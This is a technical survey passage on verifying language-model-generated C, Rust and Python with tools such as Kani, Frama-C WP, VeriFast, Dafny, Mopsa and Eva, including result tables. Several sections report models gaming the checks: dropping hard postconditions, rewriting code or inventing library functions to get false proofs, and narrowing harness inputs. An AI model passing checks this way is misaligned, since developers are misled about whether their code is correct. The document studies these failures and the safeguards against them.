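Without the assertions, the harnesses can find a wrong result only if it causes a panic or violates another built-in check. The language model also guesses the maximum size of each input. The run that found the text-conversion bug had the unwinding assertions switched off. The bug is real, but a run with the same settings could miss a violation in a later loop iteration and report no errors, as happened with the C++ contest programs.

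### Contracts drafted by language models

An AI coding assistant drafted the Hifitime contracts. It wrote an annotation, ran Kani and revised the annotation based on the result. A researcher chose the functions and reviewed the contracts. The contracts are ordinary Rust expressions, so the assistant didn't have to write in a separate language. The finished work has 153 harnesses that check functional properties.

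Kani verifies each such contract against the code, so it would catch a false statement, but it can't detect a contract that specifies too little. Delmas and colleagues argue that nobody needs to trust the contracts because Kani checks them, and they cite three that it caught. Two of these made the solver time out, the third didn't compile, and none was a false statement about the code.

In *KaPilot*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had language models write contracts for 54 unsafe functions in Rust's standard library, for which experts had already written contracts. With GPT-5, 48 of the generated contracts passed Kani, but only 31 were at least as good as the expert's. For `with_addr`, which should return a pointer with a given address, the generated postcondition required only that the pointer not be null, so a function that returned the wrong address would have passed.

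KaPilot gives the language model a function's documentation but not its code, so that mistakes in the code don't end up in the contract. One agent first turns the documentation into a list of separate safety requirements and checks that none is missing. When a single simple prompt replaced this agent, the number of good contracts fell from 31 to 6. The approach may work less well on generated code, because if a language model wrote both the documentation and the function, the same misunderstanding may be in both.

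KaPilot also tests for preconditions that exclude every execution. After a contract passes, it adds the postcondition `false` and runs the check again. The check should now fail, and if it still passes, no execution reached the end of the function. This test caught a precondition that allowed only element types that take up no memory, which left nothing to check for ordinary types. The test wouldn't have caught the weak contract for `with_addr`.

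### Rust written by coding agents

There appears to be no large study of Kani on generated Rust comparable to the FormAI measurements for C. Apart from Claude's C Compiler, the clearest examples are two systems that engineers at the monitoring company Datadog built with coding agents. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes redis-rust, which Claude Code wrote with Opus 4.5 to replace the Redis database, and Helix, which streams messages between programs.

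The first version of redis-rust compiled and passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong. The engineers then added several kinds of check, including Kani for the code that merges copies of the data after different machines have changed them. In Helix, a Kani run takes about 60 seconds, while a simulation that injects faults into the running code takes about 5. The agents therefore ran the simulation first and used Kani where they needed a stronger guarantee.

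Keles and colleagues don't attribute any bug to Kani. In their main example, which came from the simulation, Helix discarded data from memory before it had safely reached the disk, so a disk fault at the wrong moment lost it. A Kani harness could include a stand-in for a failing disk, but only if someone thought of that failure first. Kani would still miss bugs that depend on how threads interleave, because it checks only sequential code.

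## Deductive verification of model-written C and Rust

Kani needed a loop invariant to finish checking the greatest-common-divisor function. Deductive verifiers need one for every loop, along with a contract for every function. A successful proof covers every execution that meets the precondition. Writing these annotations has been slow work for experts. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's authorization engine took four person-years to verify. Language models can now write many of the annotations, but they sometimes get a proof by writing a contract that guarantees very little.

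### From annotations to proof obligations

Frama-C is a platform for analysing C programs, and its WP plugin is a deductive verifier. The annotations are in a language called ACSL. They sit in comments, which compilers ignore, so the program remains ordinary C. A contract for `percent` could look like this:

```c
/*@ requires 0 <= part <= whole <= 1000000;
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures 0 <= \result <= 100; */
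int percent(int part, int whole) {
    if (whole <= 0) return 0;
    return part * 100 / whole;
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines work as in Kani's contracts, and the `assigns` line lists the memory that the function may change. A postcondition can also use `\old` to refer to values from before the call. *CASP* (Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that swaps two integers, with the postcondition `*x == \old(*y) && *y == \old(*x)`.

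WP stands for "weakest precondition". For a statement S and a condition Q, wp(S, Q) is the weakest condition on the state before S that guarantees Q afterwards. The plugin starts from the postcondition and works backwards through the function using rules like these:

- wp(x = e, Q) is Q with e in place of x
- wp(S; T, Q) = wp(S, wp(T, Q))
- wp(if (b) S else T, Q) = (b ⇒ wp(S, Q)) ∧ (¬b ⇒ wp(T, Q))

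For example, i ≤ n holds after `i = i + 1` if i + 1 ≤ n held before it. A `return` statement works like an assignment to `\result`, so for `percent` the rules give:

(whole ≤ 0 ⇒ 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 100) ∧ (whole > 0 ⇒ 0 ≤ part × 100 / whole ≤ 100)

The proof obligation is that the precondition implies this formula. The first half is always true, and the second half follows because `part` is between 0 and `whole`. An SMT solver checks this implication for all permitted inputs at once.

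This obligation doesn't cover overflow, because WP assumes that signed arithmetic stays in range. Without the contract's limit of 1,000,000, WP could still prove that the result is between 0 and 100, even though the compiled function could return −99. Frama-C's RTE plugin adds an assertion wherever a runtime error could occur, which WP then has to prove too. In `percent`, it asserts that the product fits into an `int` and that `whole` isn't 0.

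At a loop, the backward calculation can't continue through an unknown number of iterations. For a loop `while (b) S` with invariant I, WP generates three obligations instead:

- I holds when execution reaches the loop.
- If I and b hold, then wp(S, I) holds, so one more iteration preserves I.
- If I holds and b doesn't, the condition that the code after the loop needs also holds.

As with Kani, the annotations also name a decreasing quantity to prove that the loop ends, and a callee's contract replaces its body.

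### Finding the first match

A proof can fail even when the code is correct. Wang and Sun (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, compare three versions of a function that returns the first index at which an array contains x, or −1 if there is none. WP fully proved only the third version. It is shown here in a slightly rewritten form, with loop annotations reconstructed from their description:

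```c
/*@ requires 0 <= n && \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
    ensures \result >= 0 ==> a[\result] == x;
    ensures \result == -1 ==>
      \forall integer j; 0 <= j < n ==> a[j] != x;
    ensures \result >= 0 ==>
      \forall integer j; 0 <= j < \result ==> a[j] != x; */
int find_first(const int *a, int n, int x) {
    int res = -1, i = 0;
    /*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n && -1 <= res < i;
        loop invariant res == -1 ==>
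          \forall integer j; 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] != x;
        loop invariant res >= 0 ==> a[res] == x;
        loop invariant res >= 0 ==>
          \forall integer j; 0 <= j < res ==> a[j] != x;
        loop assigns i, res;
        loop variant n - i; */
    while (i < n) {
        if (a[i] == x && res == -1) res = i;
        i++;
    }
    return res;
}
```

The last invariant is that no match comes before `res`. When the loop finds its first match, it sets `res` to `i`, so WP must prove that no match comes before `i`. This follows from the second invariant, because `res` was still −1. When the loop ends, `i` equals `n`, and the invariants imply the three postconditions. WP proved all 24 obligations for Wang and Sun's version.

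Their second version also uses an index and `res` but leaves out the last invariant, and WP proved 21 of 22 obligations. If the array is 7, 7, 0, 0 and x is 7, the remaining invariants allow the loop to end with `res` equal to 1, although the first match is at index 0. The program can't reach that state, but WP relies only on the invariants to determine what the loop does, so it can't prove that the result is the first match.

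The first version walks through the array with a pointer and returns as soon as it finds x. WP proved 10 of 19 obligations before running out of time. Wang and Sun attribute the failure to the pointer arithmetic and the early return, because no variable identifies the part of the array already searched. But as printed, this version also has no loop invariant, which alone would block the proof whatever the code's style.

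The version that WP proved isn't the best code, because it keeps scanning the array after it finds a match. A loop over `i` that returned at the first match would need only one quantified invariant, that no element before `i` equals `x`.

The contract also has a gap, because all three postconditions apply only when the result is −1 or at least 0. A function that always returned −2 would satisfy them. Adding `ensures -1 <= \result < n` would rule this out. Like Kani, WP can't detect a contract that specifies too little.

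### VeriGen-C

Wang and Sun's tool, VeriGen-C, takes a requirement in plain English and writes C code and annotations to fit each other. A language model first writes the code, with instructions to prefer simple loops and named counters, then the loop annotations, and finally the contract. WP has eight seconds to prove each obligation.

If the proof fails, the language model diagnoses the cause, and fixed rules determine what it may change. If the ACSL is invalid, the model always repairs only the annotations. If obligations remain unproved, it starts the same way, but after two such attempts it may also rewrite the code, only if the diagnosis indicates that the code's structure is blocking the proof. It may make up to five repairs to the annotations alone and three to the annotations and code together.

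After a proof succeeds, VeriGen-C checks whether the contract still reflects the requirement. Fixed rules reject contracts that have no functional postcondition. The language model then splits the requirement into clauses and matches each one with a part of the contract, and fixed rules use the matches to decide whether the contract passes. Contracts that contradict the requirement, or that state only safety facts or a range for the result, don't count as successes.

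The table shows results with GPT-5.4 on three sets of programming tasks. "Accepted" means WP proved every obligation and the contract passed the separate check. In the last two columns, VeriGen-C skipped the diagnosis and let every repair change both the code and the annotations.

| Task set | Tasks | One attempt: accepted | VeriGen-C: proved | VeriGen-C: accepted | No diagnosis: proved | No diagnosis: accepted |
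|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 164 | 5.5% | 57.9% | 44.5% | 48.8% | 23.8% |
| FM-Bench | 70 | 44.3% | 87.1% | 80.0% | 82.9% | 12.9% |
| LiveCodeBench Lite | 201 | 6.5% | 70.6% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 26.9% |

On HumanEval-X, 142 of the 164 single attempts failed before any proof began, because Frama-C or an earlier check rejected their annotations. Repair fixed many of these failures and accounted for 53 of VeriGen-C's 95 proofs on the benchmark.

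Without diagnosis, WP proved 58 programs on FM-Bench, almost as many as with diagnosis, but this proof rate is misleading because 46 of the 58 had contracts with no content specific to the task. When the language model could change everything at once, it apparently often got a proof by dropping the postconditions that were hard to prove.

Switching to a language model with a higher proof rate doesn't guarantee better contracts either. On HumanEval-X, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 124 programs through WP and GPT-5.4 got 95, but the numbers of accepted contracts were close, at 77 and 73.

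An accepted contract may cover only part of the requirement, because covering one branch is enough to pass the check. For `find_first`, a contract that required only `a[\result] == x` for non-negative results could pass, even though a function that returned the last match would satisfy it. An expert reviewed all 298 proved programs and agreed with the check's decision to accept or reject the contract on 290. In four of the other eight, the check had accepted a contract that contradicted the requirement. Wang and Sun don't list the RTE plugin among their settings, so the proofs may not rule out overflow.

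### Other ways to generate ACSL

*AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also writes C and ACSL from plain-English requirements, but it develops several candidates at once, starting with five annotated programs. In each of up to five rounds, the language model gets pairs of programs with their Frama-C reports and improves one program in each pair using ideas from the other. It then revises some of the results again based on their own reports. A program scores one point if Frama-C accepts its annotations and another if WP proves them, and the search stops when a program scores both points.

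At its best, AutoICE verified 90.36% of the programs, compared with 85.36% for a simple repair loop that made about as many language-model calls. When the requirements described only the function's purpose, the headline result was 88.33% against 65%, using DeepSeek-R1 on 12 problems. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures for the same problems were 83.33% and 81.67%.

The prompts ask the language model to stay consistent with the requirement, but the score doesn't measure how much the contract specifies, so a program with a nearly empty contract can still score two points. AutoICE's 90% is therefore comparable with the "proved" column for VeriGen-C, not the "accepted" column, although the problems differ.

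Another approach infers the contract from existing code. *AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) first uses static analysis to list a function's arithmetic, loops and possible results. A language model then writes ACSL annotations from this list and revises them using feedback from WP. With Gemini 3, the tool wrote valid annotations for 98% of 604 programs, and WP fully proved 96% of these.

These proofs show that the code meets its contract, but the contract was inferred from the code. If `find_first` returned the last match by mistake, the inferred contract would probably require the last match, and the proof would succeed. The preconditions are more useful for finding bugs. For a function that averages an array, they would require a size above 0 and elements small enough not to overflow the sum. WP could then check whether callers meet these conditions.

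A language model may not be the best tool for safety properties alone. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026) compared two rule-based methods, the RTE plugin and a script, with three language models on 355 C files from the CASP project. They concluded that the rule-based methods are more reliable, particularly for safety.

This is plausible because safety annotations follow directly from the code. Wherever there is a division, the RTE plugin adds an assertion that the divisor isn't 0, whatever the function is for, and the resulting obligation is usually small. The plugin won't miss a division, whereas a language model might, and a missing annotation doesn't show up as a failed proof. The language models could also write functional contracts and loop invariants, which are harder to prove, and they had only one attempt and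 no feedback.

The measurements are weaker support for the conclusion. On average, about 99% of one rule-based method's obligations were proved, but only about 72% of the other's, which is lower than for any of the language models (about 81% to 95%). The paper's tables are inconsistent about which rule-based method had which result. The percentages also depend on how many obligations each method created, so a method could score well by creating few obligations. The averages cover different numbers of files, from about 110 to about 200.

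A sensible approach would be to generate the safety assertions with the RTE plugin and have the language model write the preconditions and invariants needed to prove them.

### Separation logic and VeriFast

Programs that change linked data structures are harder to verify, because a write through one pointer might change the data another pointer refers to. Separation logic deals with this by tracking which memory a function owns. For a list cell `p`, the formula `p->val |-> 5 &*& p->next |-> q` means that the cell holds 5, the next cell is `q`, and the current function owns both fields. The symbol `&*&` also requires the memory on its two sides to be separate. If a function owns `p->val |-> 5 &*& r->val |-> 8`, then `p` and `r` must be different cells, so writing to `p->val` can't change `r->val`. A function may access only memory it owns, so a proof also rules out the use of null pointers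 and freed memory.

VeriFast is a verifier based on separation logic for C, Java and Rust. To keep contracts short, programmers give names to descriptions of memory, and they often have to tell the tool when to unfold a name and when to fold it again. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ability of GPT-4o to Generate Verifiable Specifications in VeriFast*, describe a function that increases a counter by one, much like this:

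```c
void add_one(struct Counter *ctr)
//@ requires Counter(ctr, ?n) &*& n < INT_MAX;
//@ ensures Counter(ctr, n + 1);
{
    //@ open Counter(ctr, n);
    ctr->value = ctr->value + 1;
    //@ close Counter(ctr, n + 1);
}
```

`Counter(ctr, ?n)` means `ctr` points to a counter whose current value is `n`. The `open` line exposes the field `ctr->value` so the code can use it, and the `close` line puts the field back into `Counter` with its new value.

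Lists need many more annotations. In the 2026 study's example, a function that adds a cell to the end of a list has 16 lines of code and 34 lines of supporting annotations. The loop invariant divides the list into the cells already visited, the current cell and the remaining cells. The proof has to rejoin these parts at the end, but VeriFast can't prove by itself that two adjoining list segments form a longer one. The programmer has to state this as a lemma, prove it by induction and apply it in the right places.

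In the 2024 study, only 9 of GPT-4o's 126 annotated programs passed verification. The larger 2026 study used 303 C functions from 60 programs. The researchers gave each function to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with three kinds of description, ranging from plain English to a nearly complete formal contract. Each model also received relevant examples and extracts from the VeriFast tutorial.

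VeriFast verified 31.4% of the 2,727 outputs. The share depended mostly on the kind of function:

| Main feature of the function | Verified |
|---|---|
| Simpler use of heap memory | 51.2% |
| Recursive structures such as lists | 30.9% |
| Concurrency | 12.3% |
| Loops | 11.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 44.2% when it started from the most complete contracts. All three models are now old, and each had only one attempt, without seeing VeriFast's error messages, so the percentages probably underestimate what a current coding agent could do with repeated attempts.

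To find out why proofs failed, Fan and colleagues repaired 354 of the outputs by hand and recorded 1,652 errors. Only 6% were logical mistakes, such as an invariant too weak to imply the result. Another 23% were syntax or type errors, and 71% came from annotations that were logically sound but didn't give VeriFast enough help. The researchers attribute these last two groups, 94% of the errors, to gaps in knowledge of the tool.

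That description is a little too broad, because the 94% includes missing lemmas, and finding the right lemma is part of the proof. But many of the errors were routine. VeriFast's option to add simple `open` and `close` lines automatically would have fixed 39.4% of the errors in those lines. The sample concentrated on functions with low success rates, so the mix of errors may differ for easier code.

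In 9% of the outputs, the language model also changed the C code so that it behaved differently or didn't compile, so a tool that generates annotations should also compare the code before and after annotation. Because people wrote the functions in this study, the results measure how well language models annotate C, not how often generated C is correct.

### Deductive verifiers for Rust

Safe Rust avoids much of this annotation work because the compiler already tracks memory ownership. The Rust verifier Prusti derives much of the ownership part of its proofs from the program's types. Creusot, another verifier, uses the same information to translate the program into formulas that don't need a separate description of memory. Users of both tools still write loop invariants and contracts, which look much like Kani's.

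The compiler can't check ownership for raw pointers in unsafe Rust, so the verifier needs separation logic again, which VeriFast and Gillian-Rust both use. Fan and colleagues tested only C, so their 31.4% figure may not apply to VeriFast's Rust version. In safe Rust, a language model should have fewer chances to make the memory errors that were common in the C annotations, but it would still have to find loop invariants.

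Fan and colleagues review research on language models and Rust proofs, all of which used Verus, a tool that adds syntax for specifications and proofs to Rust. One project divided each proof into small tasks for GPT-4 and combined the answers using static analysis. Another had GPT-4o generate annotations, then trained a new language model on them. A third, AutoVerus, assigned different kinds of annotation to different agents, and the agents revised the annotations when proofs failed. These methods can help with generated Rust, but the code must use only the part of the language that Verus supports.

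### Languages without a mature verifier

Python programs are harder to verify directly. In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) tried Nagini, an existing Python verifier, on 206 short programs. With its default settings, Nagini proved none of them, mainly because most had no type annotations. After a coding agent added types, nearly all the programs got as far as verification, but Nagini proved only 2%. Lahiri attributes this to a lack of both preconditions and descriptions of library functions.

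The alternative is to translate the program into a verification language and prove properties of the translation. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) has Claude Sonnet 4 add types to a Python function and translate it into WhyML, the language of the verification platform Why3. The model also writes the contract. If the proof fails, the model gets the error messages and can rewrite the WhyML program up to ten times.

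Nine of ten test functions passed verification, and `bubble_sort` never did. Two of the nine passed only after significant changes. For `binary_search`, the translation replaced floating-point numbers with integers, which removes rounding and the special value "not a number", which isn't equal to anything, including itself. For `sum_array`, the language model replaced the loop with a recursive function in its tenth attempt. The recursive function may compute the same sum, but nobody proved that it does.

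Lahiri's method makes such changes harder. GPT-5.6 Sol first uses the documentation to describe the library functions and write the precondition, then translates the Python program into Dafny. During these stages, it doesn't see the property to be proved, so it can't adapt the translation to make the proof easier. Each translated line must quote the Python line it came from or be marked as an addition. During the proof search, the language model may add lemmas and invariants, but automatic checks reject changes to the translated program, the precondition or the property.

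The same method can prove that a program is wrong. In Lahiri's example, a function should add 1 to every number in a list and return the average, but it adds 1 only to the total. For the list [0, 0], it returns 1/2 instead of 1. The language model proposes this input, and Dafny proves that the result violates the property. This is better evidence of a bug than a failed proof, which may only mean that a lemma is missing.

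Half of the 206 programs were correct and half had a known bug. The method reached a verdict on 128, and 118 of those verdicts (92%) were right. When Lahiri gave the language model the whole task at once, with no restrictions, it "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. In 57% of the false proofs, it had rewritten the code. In another 35%, it had changed the meaning of the property by inventing its own library functions, and the rest relied on an explicit assumption.

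Lahiri also tried a version that translated Python into C and ran CBMC. The CBMC version can't prove a program correct, but it found counterexamples for 65 of the 103 buggy programs and wrongly flagged 7 correct ones, while the Dafny version refuted 47 and wrongly flagged 6.

The stages don't make the translation reliable. Dafny verified five programs labelled buggy. One label was wrong, because the bug appeared only for inputs that the documentation excluded. In three of the other cases, the precondition or the types were too narrow. Two of those three translations allowed only lists of integers, although the Python functions also accepted floating-point numbers and failed on them.

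The last false proof involved a function that should have returned the largest element of a list but added 1 to it. The property compared the result with Python's built-in `max`. When the language model wrote a Dafny version of `max`, it copied the loop from the buggy function, including the extra 1. Dafny then correctly proved that the function agreed with this version of `max`. Running the Python function on `[1, 2, 3]` would have exposed the bug.

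## Sound static analyzers and heuristic bug finders

Static analyzers don't need the annotations that deductive verifiers do. Sound analyzers such as Mopsa cover every execution and find simple loop invariants themselves, but they also warn about correct code. Bug finders such as Semgrep don't guarantee that coverage, but they are faster, easier to set up or produce fewer warnings. Nearly all measurements on generated code come from bug finders.

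### Running a program on ranges

Mopsa, like most sound analyzers, uses abstract interpretation, a theory that *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024) traces to a 1977 paper by Cousot and Cousot. The analyzer runs the program on descriptions of values instead of actual values. The simplest description is an interval. If `x` lies in [0, 10], then `x + 5` lies in [5, 15], and inside `if (x > 3)` the interval for `x` shrinks to [4, 10]. Where two branches join, the analyzer takes the smallest interval that contains both results. An interval contains every value that can occur, and possibly some that can't. So if no value in the interval can cause an error at a line, no execution can cause that error there.

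Loops need an extra step, called widening, because an analyzer that followed them one iteration at a time might never finish. The corrected `fill` loop writes to the four-element array `a` while `i < n`, with `n` at most 4. The interval for `i` is [0, 0] at the start and [0, 1] after one iteration. Because the upper end has grown, widening raises it to the largest value an `unsigned` can hold.

The analyzer then checks that the wide interval covers one more iteration. Inside the loop, the condition `i < n` limits `i` to [0, 3], so the write to `a[i]` is safe. The increment gives [1, 4], which the wide interval contains, so the analysis ends. With the original mistake, `i <= n`, the interval inside the loop would be [0, 4] and the analyzer would warn about `a[4]`. The analysis would take the same number of steps for an array of a million elements, whereas a bounded model checker might need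 a million copies of the loop body.

### A false alarm and three ways to remove it

The following function turns a flag into a sign and divides by it:

```c
int signed_ten(int flag) {
    int b = (flag != 0);
    int d = 2 * b - 1;
    return 10 / d;
}
```

The variable `b` is 0 or 1, so `d` is −1 or 1 and the division is always safe. An analyzer that uses intervals computes [0, 1] for `b`, [0, 2] for `2 * b` and [−1, 1] for `d`. It warns of a division by zero because an interval that contains −1 and 1 must also contain 0.

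One solution is to analyse the two cases separately. With `b` = 0 the interval for `d` is [−1, −1], with `b` = 1 it is [1, 1], and neither contains 0. Mopsa can split cases like this, and *Try-Mopsa* (2025) lists the feature as trace and state partitioning. Splitting everywhere would take too much computation, because 20 independent flags already give more than a million combinations. Tracking whether each number is odd or even also works here and takes less computation. `2 * b` is even, so `d` is odd and can't be 0.

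A more powerful abstraction doesn't always help. Mopsa also offers octagons and polyhedra, which *Abstract interpretation of Michelson smart-contracts* (2022) describes as ways to infer linear relations between variables. Polyhedra can keep the relation d = 2b − 1, but they usually allow fractional values, so they don't rule out b = 1/2, which gives d = 0. The warning would remain unless the analyzer also used the fact that `b` is a whole number.

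A bounded model checker settles the question with a single solver query for values where b is 0 or 1, d = 2b − 1, and d = 0. No such values exist, and because the function has no loop, this is a full proof that d is never 0.

### What the absence of a warning means

Besides Mopsa, the best-known sound analyzers for C are NASA's IKOS; Eva, another Frama-C plugin; and Astrée, a commercial tool used on Airbus flight-control software. They look mainly for runtime errors such as overflows and invalid memory accesses. Mopsa also checks C programs for invalid calls to the C library, and Python programs for type errors and uncaught exceptions. If one of these tools finishes without a warning, the program has none of the errors that the tool checks for, provided the tool's assumptions hold.

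As in a unit proof, these assumptions cover the inputs and the stand-ins for missing code. Integer type sizes must also match those of the target machine. A developer also has to check that the analysis reached the code in question, because if the analyzer finds that every execution fails at a particular line, it treats the code after that line as unreachable and gives no warnings there.

For bug finders, the absence of a warning is much weaker evidence:

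| Tool | How it looks for errors | What no warning means |
|---|---|---|
| Clang Static Analyzer | Follows separate paths through C and C++ code | No error found on the paths it followed within its limits |
| Infer | Summarises how each function uses memory and combines the summaries | No error that the summaries exposed |
| Cppcheck | Applies checks for typical C and C++ errors, designed to give few false alarms | No error that those checks could recognise |
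| CodeQL | Stores the code in a database and runs queries on it | No match for the chosen queries |
| Semgrep | Compares the code with patterns | No match for the chosen patterns |

CodeQL's database includes data-flow graphs (*Security of LLM-generated Code*, 2026), so a query can follow untrusted input from a web form to a database command. Such a flow is a security weakness but not a runtime error, so a tool like Eva wouldn't check for it. The two kinds of analyzer therefore detect only some of the same flaws.

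Bug finders are also much easier to run on code from many sources. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) ran CodeQL on 7,696 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files from public GitHub repositories, totaling 1.2 million lines, and only 1.5% of the files had syntax errors. ESBMC, by comparison, initially failed to parse more than half of the C++ contest programs described earlier.

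### Warning rates on generated code

A count of warnings is hard to interpret unless someone determines which programs are insecure. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers examine 1,080 programs that GPT-4o wrote for 108 security-related tasks. The reviewers checked each program only for the one kind of weakness its task targeted.

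In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) mainly studied using warnings to repair code, but first measured how well warnings from Semgrep and Bandit, a bug finder for Python, predict insecure code. They used three sets of Python tasks and counted only programs that worked. To determine whether a program was insecure, they ran security tests for SecEvalPlus, attacked the running web applications for BaxBench, and had a language model judge the code for RiskyPy.

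| Generated programs | Tool | Programs | Insecure | Flagged | Share of flagged programs that were insecure | Share of insecure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | CodeQL | 1,080 | 39% | 20% | 67% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | Semgrep | 1,080 | 39% | 40% | 52% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, SecEvalPlus | Semgrep, Bandit | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, BaxBench | Semgrep, Bandit | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
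| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, RiskyPy | Semgrep, Bandit | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

Going by its reported figures, CodeQL correctly flagged about 140 programs, raised about 70 false alarms and missed about 280 weaknesses. Semgrep correctly flagged about 230 programs but raised about 210 false alarms. The reviewers ignored other kinds of weakness, so some of these false alarms may be real problems. Firouzi and Ghafari also report that CodeQL agreed with the reviewers on 61% of the programs, which is no better than calling every program secure. The 61% seems too low, since the precision and recall they report imply about 68%.

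For the Python tasks, a warning is a poor indicator of whether a program is insecure. On BaxBench, attacks succeeded against 38.6% of the flagged applications and 41.0% of all applications. Semgrep's most frequent warning there was about servers that accept connections on every network address, which the task requires them to do. On SecEvalPlus, the tools missed more than 94% of the insecure programs written by each of the three language models that Lunghi and colleagues tested, because many of the weaknesses have no recognisable code pattern.

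RiskyPy looks better only because its creators chose tasks for which the analyzers had flagged solutions. Its labels are also uncertain, since two experts who reviewed the same 50 programs agreed on only 33. The language model used as a judge agreed with each expert slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

### Sound analyzers on human-written C

Sound analyzers have hardly been tried on generated code. Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed papers from leading software-engineering venues in 2025, and the security and quality checkers in those papers were all bug finders, such as CodeQL, Bandit and SonarQube. The FormAI dataset would be a natural test for sound analyzers because it contains complete C programs.

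For now, the closest evidence comes from human-written C in SV-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. According to Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, a verifier earns 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a confirmed violation. It loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. Each run may use up to 15 minutes of processor time. Mopsa won the category for real software systems with 2,746 of 7,140 points. The results that SV-COMP (2026) published for its parts vary widely:

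| Human-written programs | Property | Correct programs | Programs with a violation | Mopsa's score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux drivers | Error function unreachable | 2,122 | 196 | 3,456 | 4,440 |
| Large Linux drivers | Error function unreachable | 8 | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| Programs using the uthash library | No signed overflow | 27 | 0 | 50 | 54 |
| GNU coreutils | No signed overflow | 29 | 0 | 4 | 58 |
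| Linux drivers | Memory safety | 4 | 138 | 8 | 146 |

Mopsa proved 25 of the 27 uthash programs free of overflow, but it scored only 4 points on coreutils, the equivalent of two proofs. It did well on the large drivers, where ESBMC scored nothing. Nearly all the programs in the last group contain a violation, and Mopsa scored far below the 68 points earned by Symbiotic, a tool that searches for failing executions. A sound analyzer can warn about all of these violations and still earn no points, because a warning doesn't show that any execution fails.

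The organisers also ran Infer, without its developers' support. It scored −448 on the 29 coreutils programs, none of which has an overflow, so it must have raised 28 false alarms. But programmers normally use Infer to get a list of possible bugs, not a verdict on every program, so the score is a poor guide to how useful it is in practice.

### Letting a language model dismiss warnings

Developers can tolerate more false alarms if a language model sorts the warnings first, and reported success rates are often high. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes an evaluation in which two experts reviewed 50 randomly chosen warnings, confirmed 43 as false alarms and couldn't classify the other seven. The language model dismissed 37 of the 43 false alarms. Because the sample contained no confirmed bugs, the evaluation didn't measure how often the model would dismiss a real bug.

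The opposite imbalance can also mislead. In another evaluation, about 85% of the warnings were worth acting on. A method that kept every warning would remove no false alarms but still score about 0.92 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, argue that dismissing a warning requires more evidence than confirming one. A single failing execution confirms a bug, but a dismissal is correct only if no execution fails. They give an example from an Android sound driver, simplified here:

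```c
int items[16];

int put_items(struct control *c) {
    if (c->value[0] > 16) return -EINVAL;
    int n = c->value[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        items[i] = c->value[i];
    return 0;
}
```

A user can make `n` larger than 16 despite the check, because the user controls `value[0]`, which has 64 bits, and `n` has only 32. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative, but converting it to 32 bits gives 17. The loop then writes to `items[16]`, past the end of the array. Human reviewers and an earlier filter based on a language model had both missed this bug.

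### How EVIDENT uses Eva to decide

In Li and colleagues' tool, EVIDENT, the language model writes a C harness for each warning but doesn't decide whether the warning is real. The harness sets up just enough of the driver's environment to reach the reported line. Eva then analyses the harness together with the real driver code. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva proves that the reported error can't occur. If Eva can't prove this or times out, the warning stays on the list.

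The harness could hide the bug if it allowed too few input values. If the language model limited `value[0]` to the plausible range from 0 to 16, Eva would correctly find no error in the harness, but the driver would still be vulnerable. EVIDENT therefore has the harness mark each numeric input as arbitrary, so that the input's C type, rather than the language model, determines its range.

The harness may call the reported function directly, skipping its callers and their checks, so Eva may analyze inputs that the real driver would reject. These extra inputs can preserve a false alarm but can't hide a bug, whereas AutoSOUP can miss a bug if its assumptions about callers are wrong.

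Before accepting a proof, EVIDENT checks the harness in three ways:

- Each numeric input must still have its full range when execution enters the driver. In one rejected harness, the language model had added its own bounds check before the call.
- Eva must reach the reported line. In another harness, an object had the wrong layout, so Eva found an invalid access earlier and never analysed that line.
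- Eva must not skip part of the reported data flow and then reach a later part. This happened when the language model left a callback empty and the driver took a fallback path.

When a check fails, the language model gets the reason and tries again.

### Results on 200 kernel warnings

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about human-written Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with Codex and with BugLens, an existing filter, both of which let the language model decide which warnings are real. They also tested variants of EVIDENT with parts removed.

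| Method | Language model | False alarms dismissed, of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | GPT-5.5 | 102 | 0 |
| EVIDENT | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 0 |
| EVIDENT | GLM-5.1 | 94 | 0 |
| EVIDENT | GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | 0 |
| BugLens | GPT-5.5 | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | GPT-5.5 | 123 | 11 |
| EVIDENT, language model chooses ranges, no harness checks | GPT-5.5 | 116 | 9 |
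| EVIDENT, full ranges, no harness checks | GPT-5.5 | 99 | 1 |
| EVIDENT, language model makes the final decision | GPT-5.5 | 98 | 4 |

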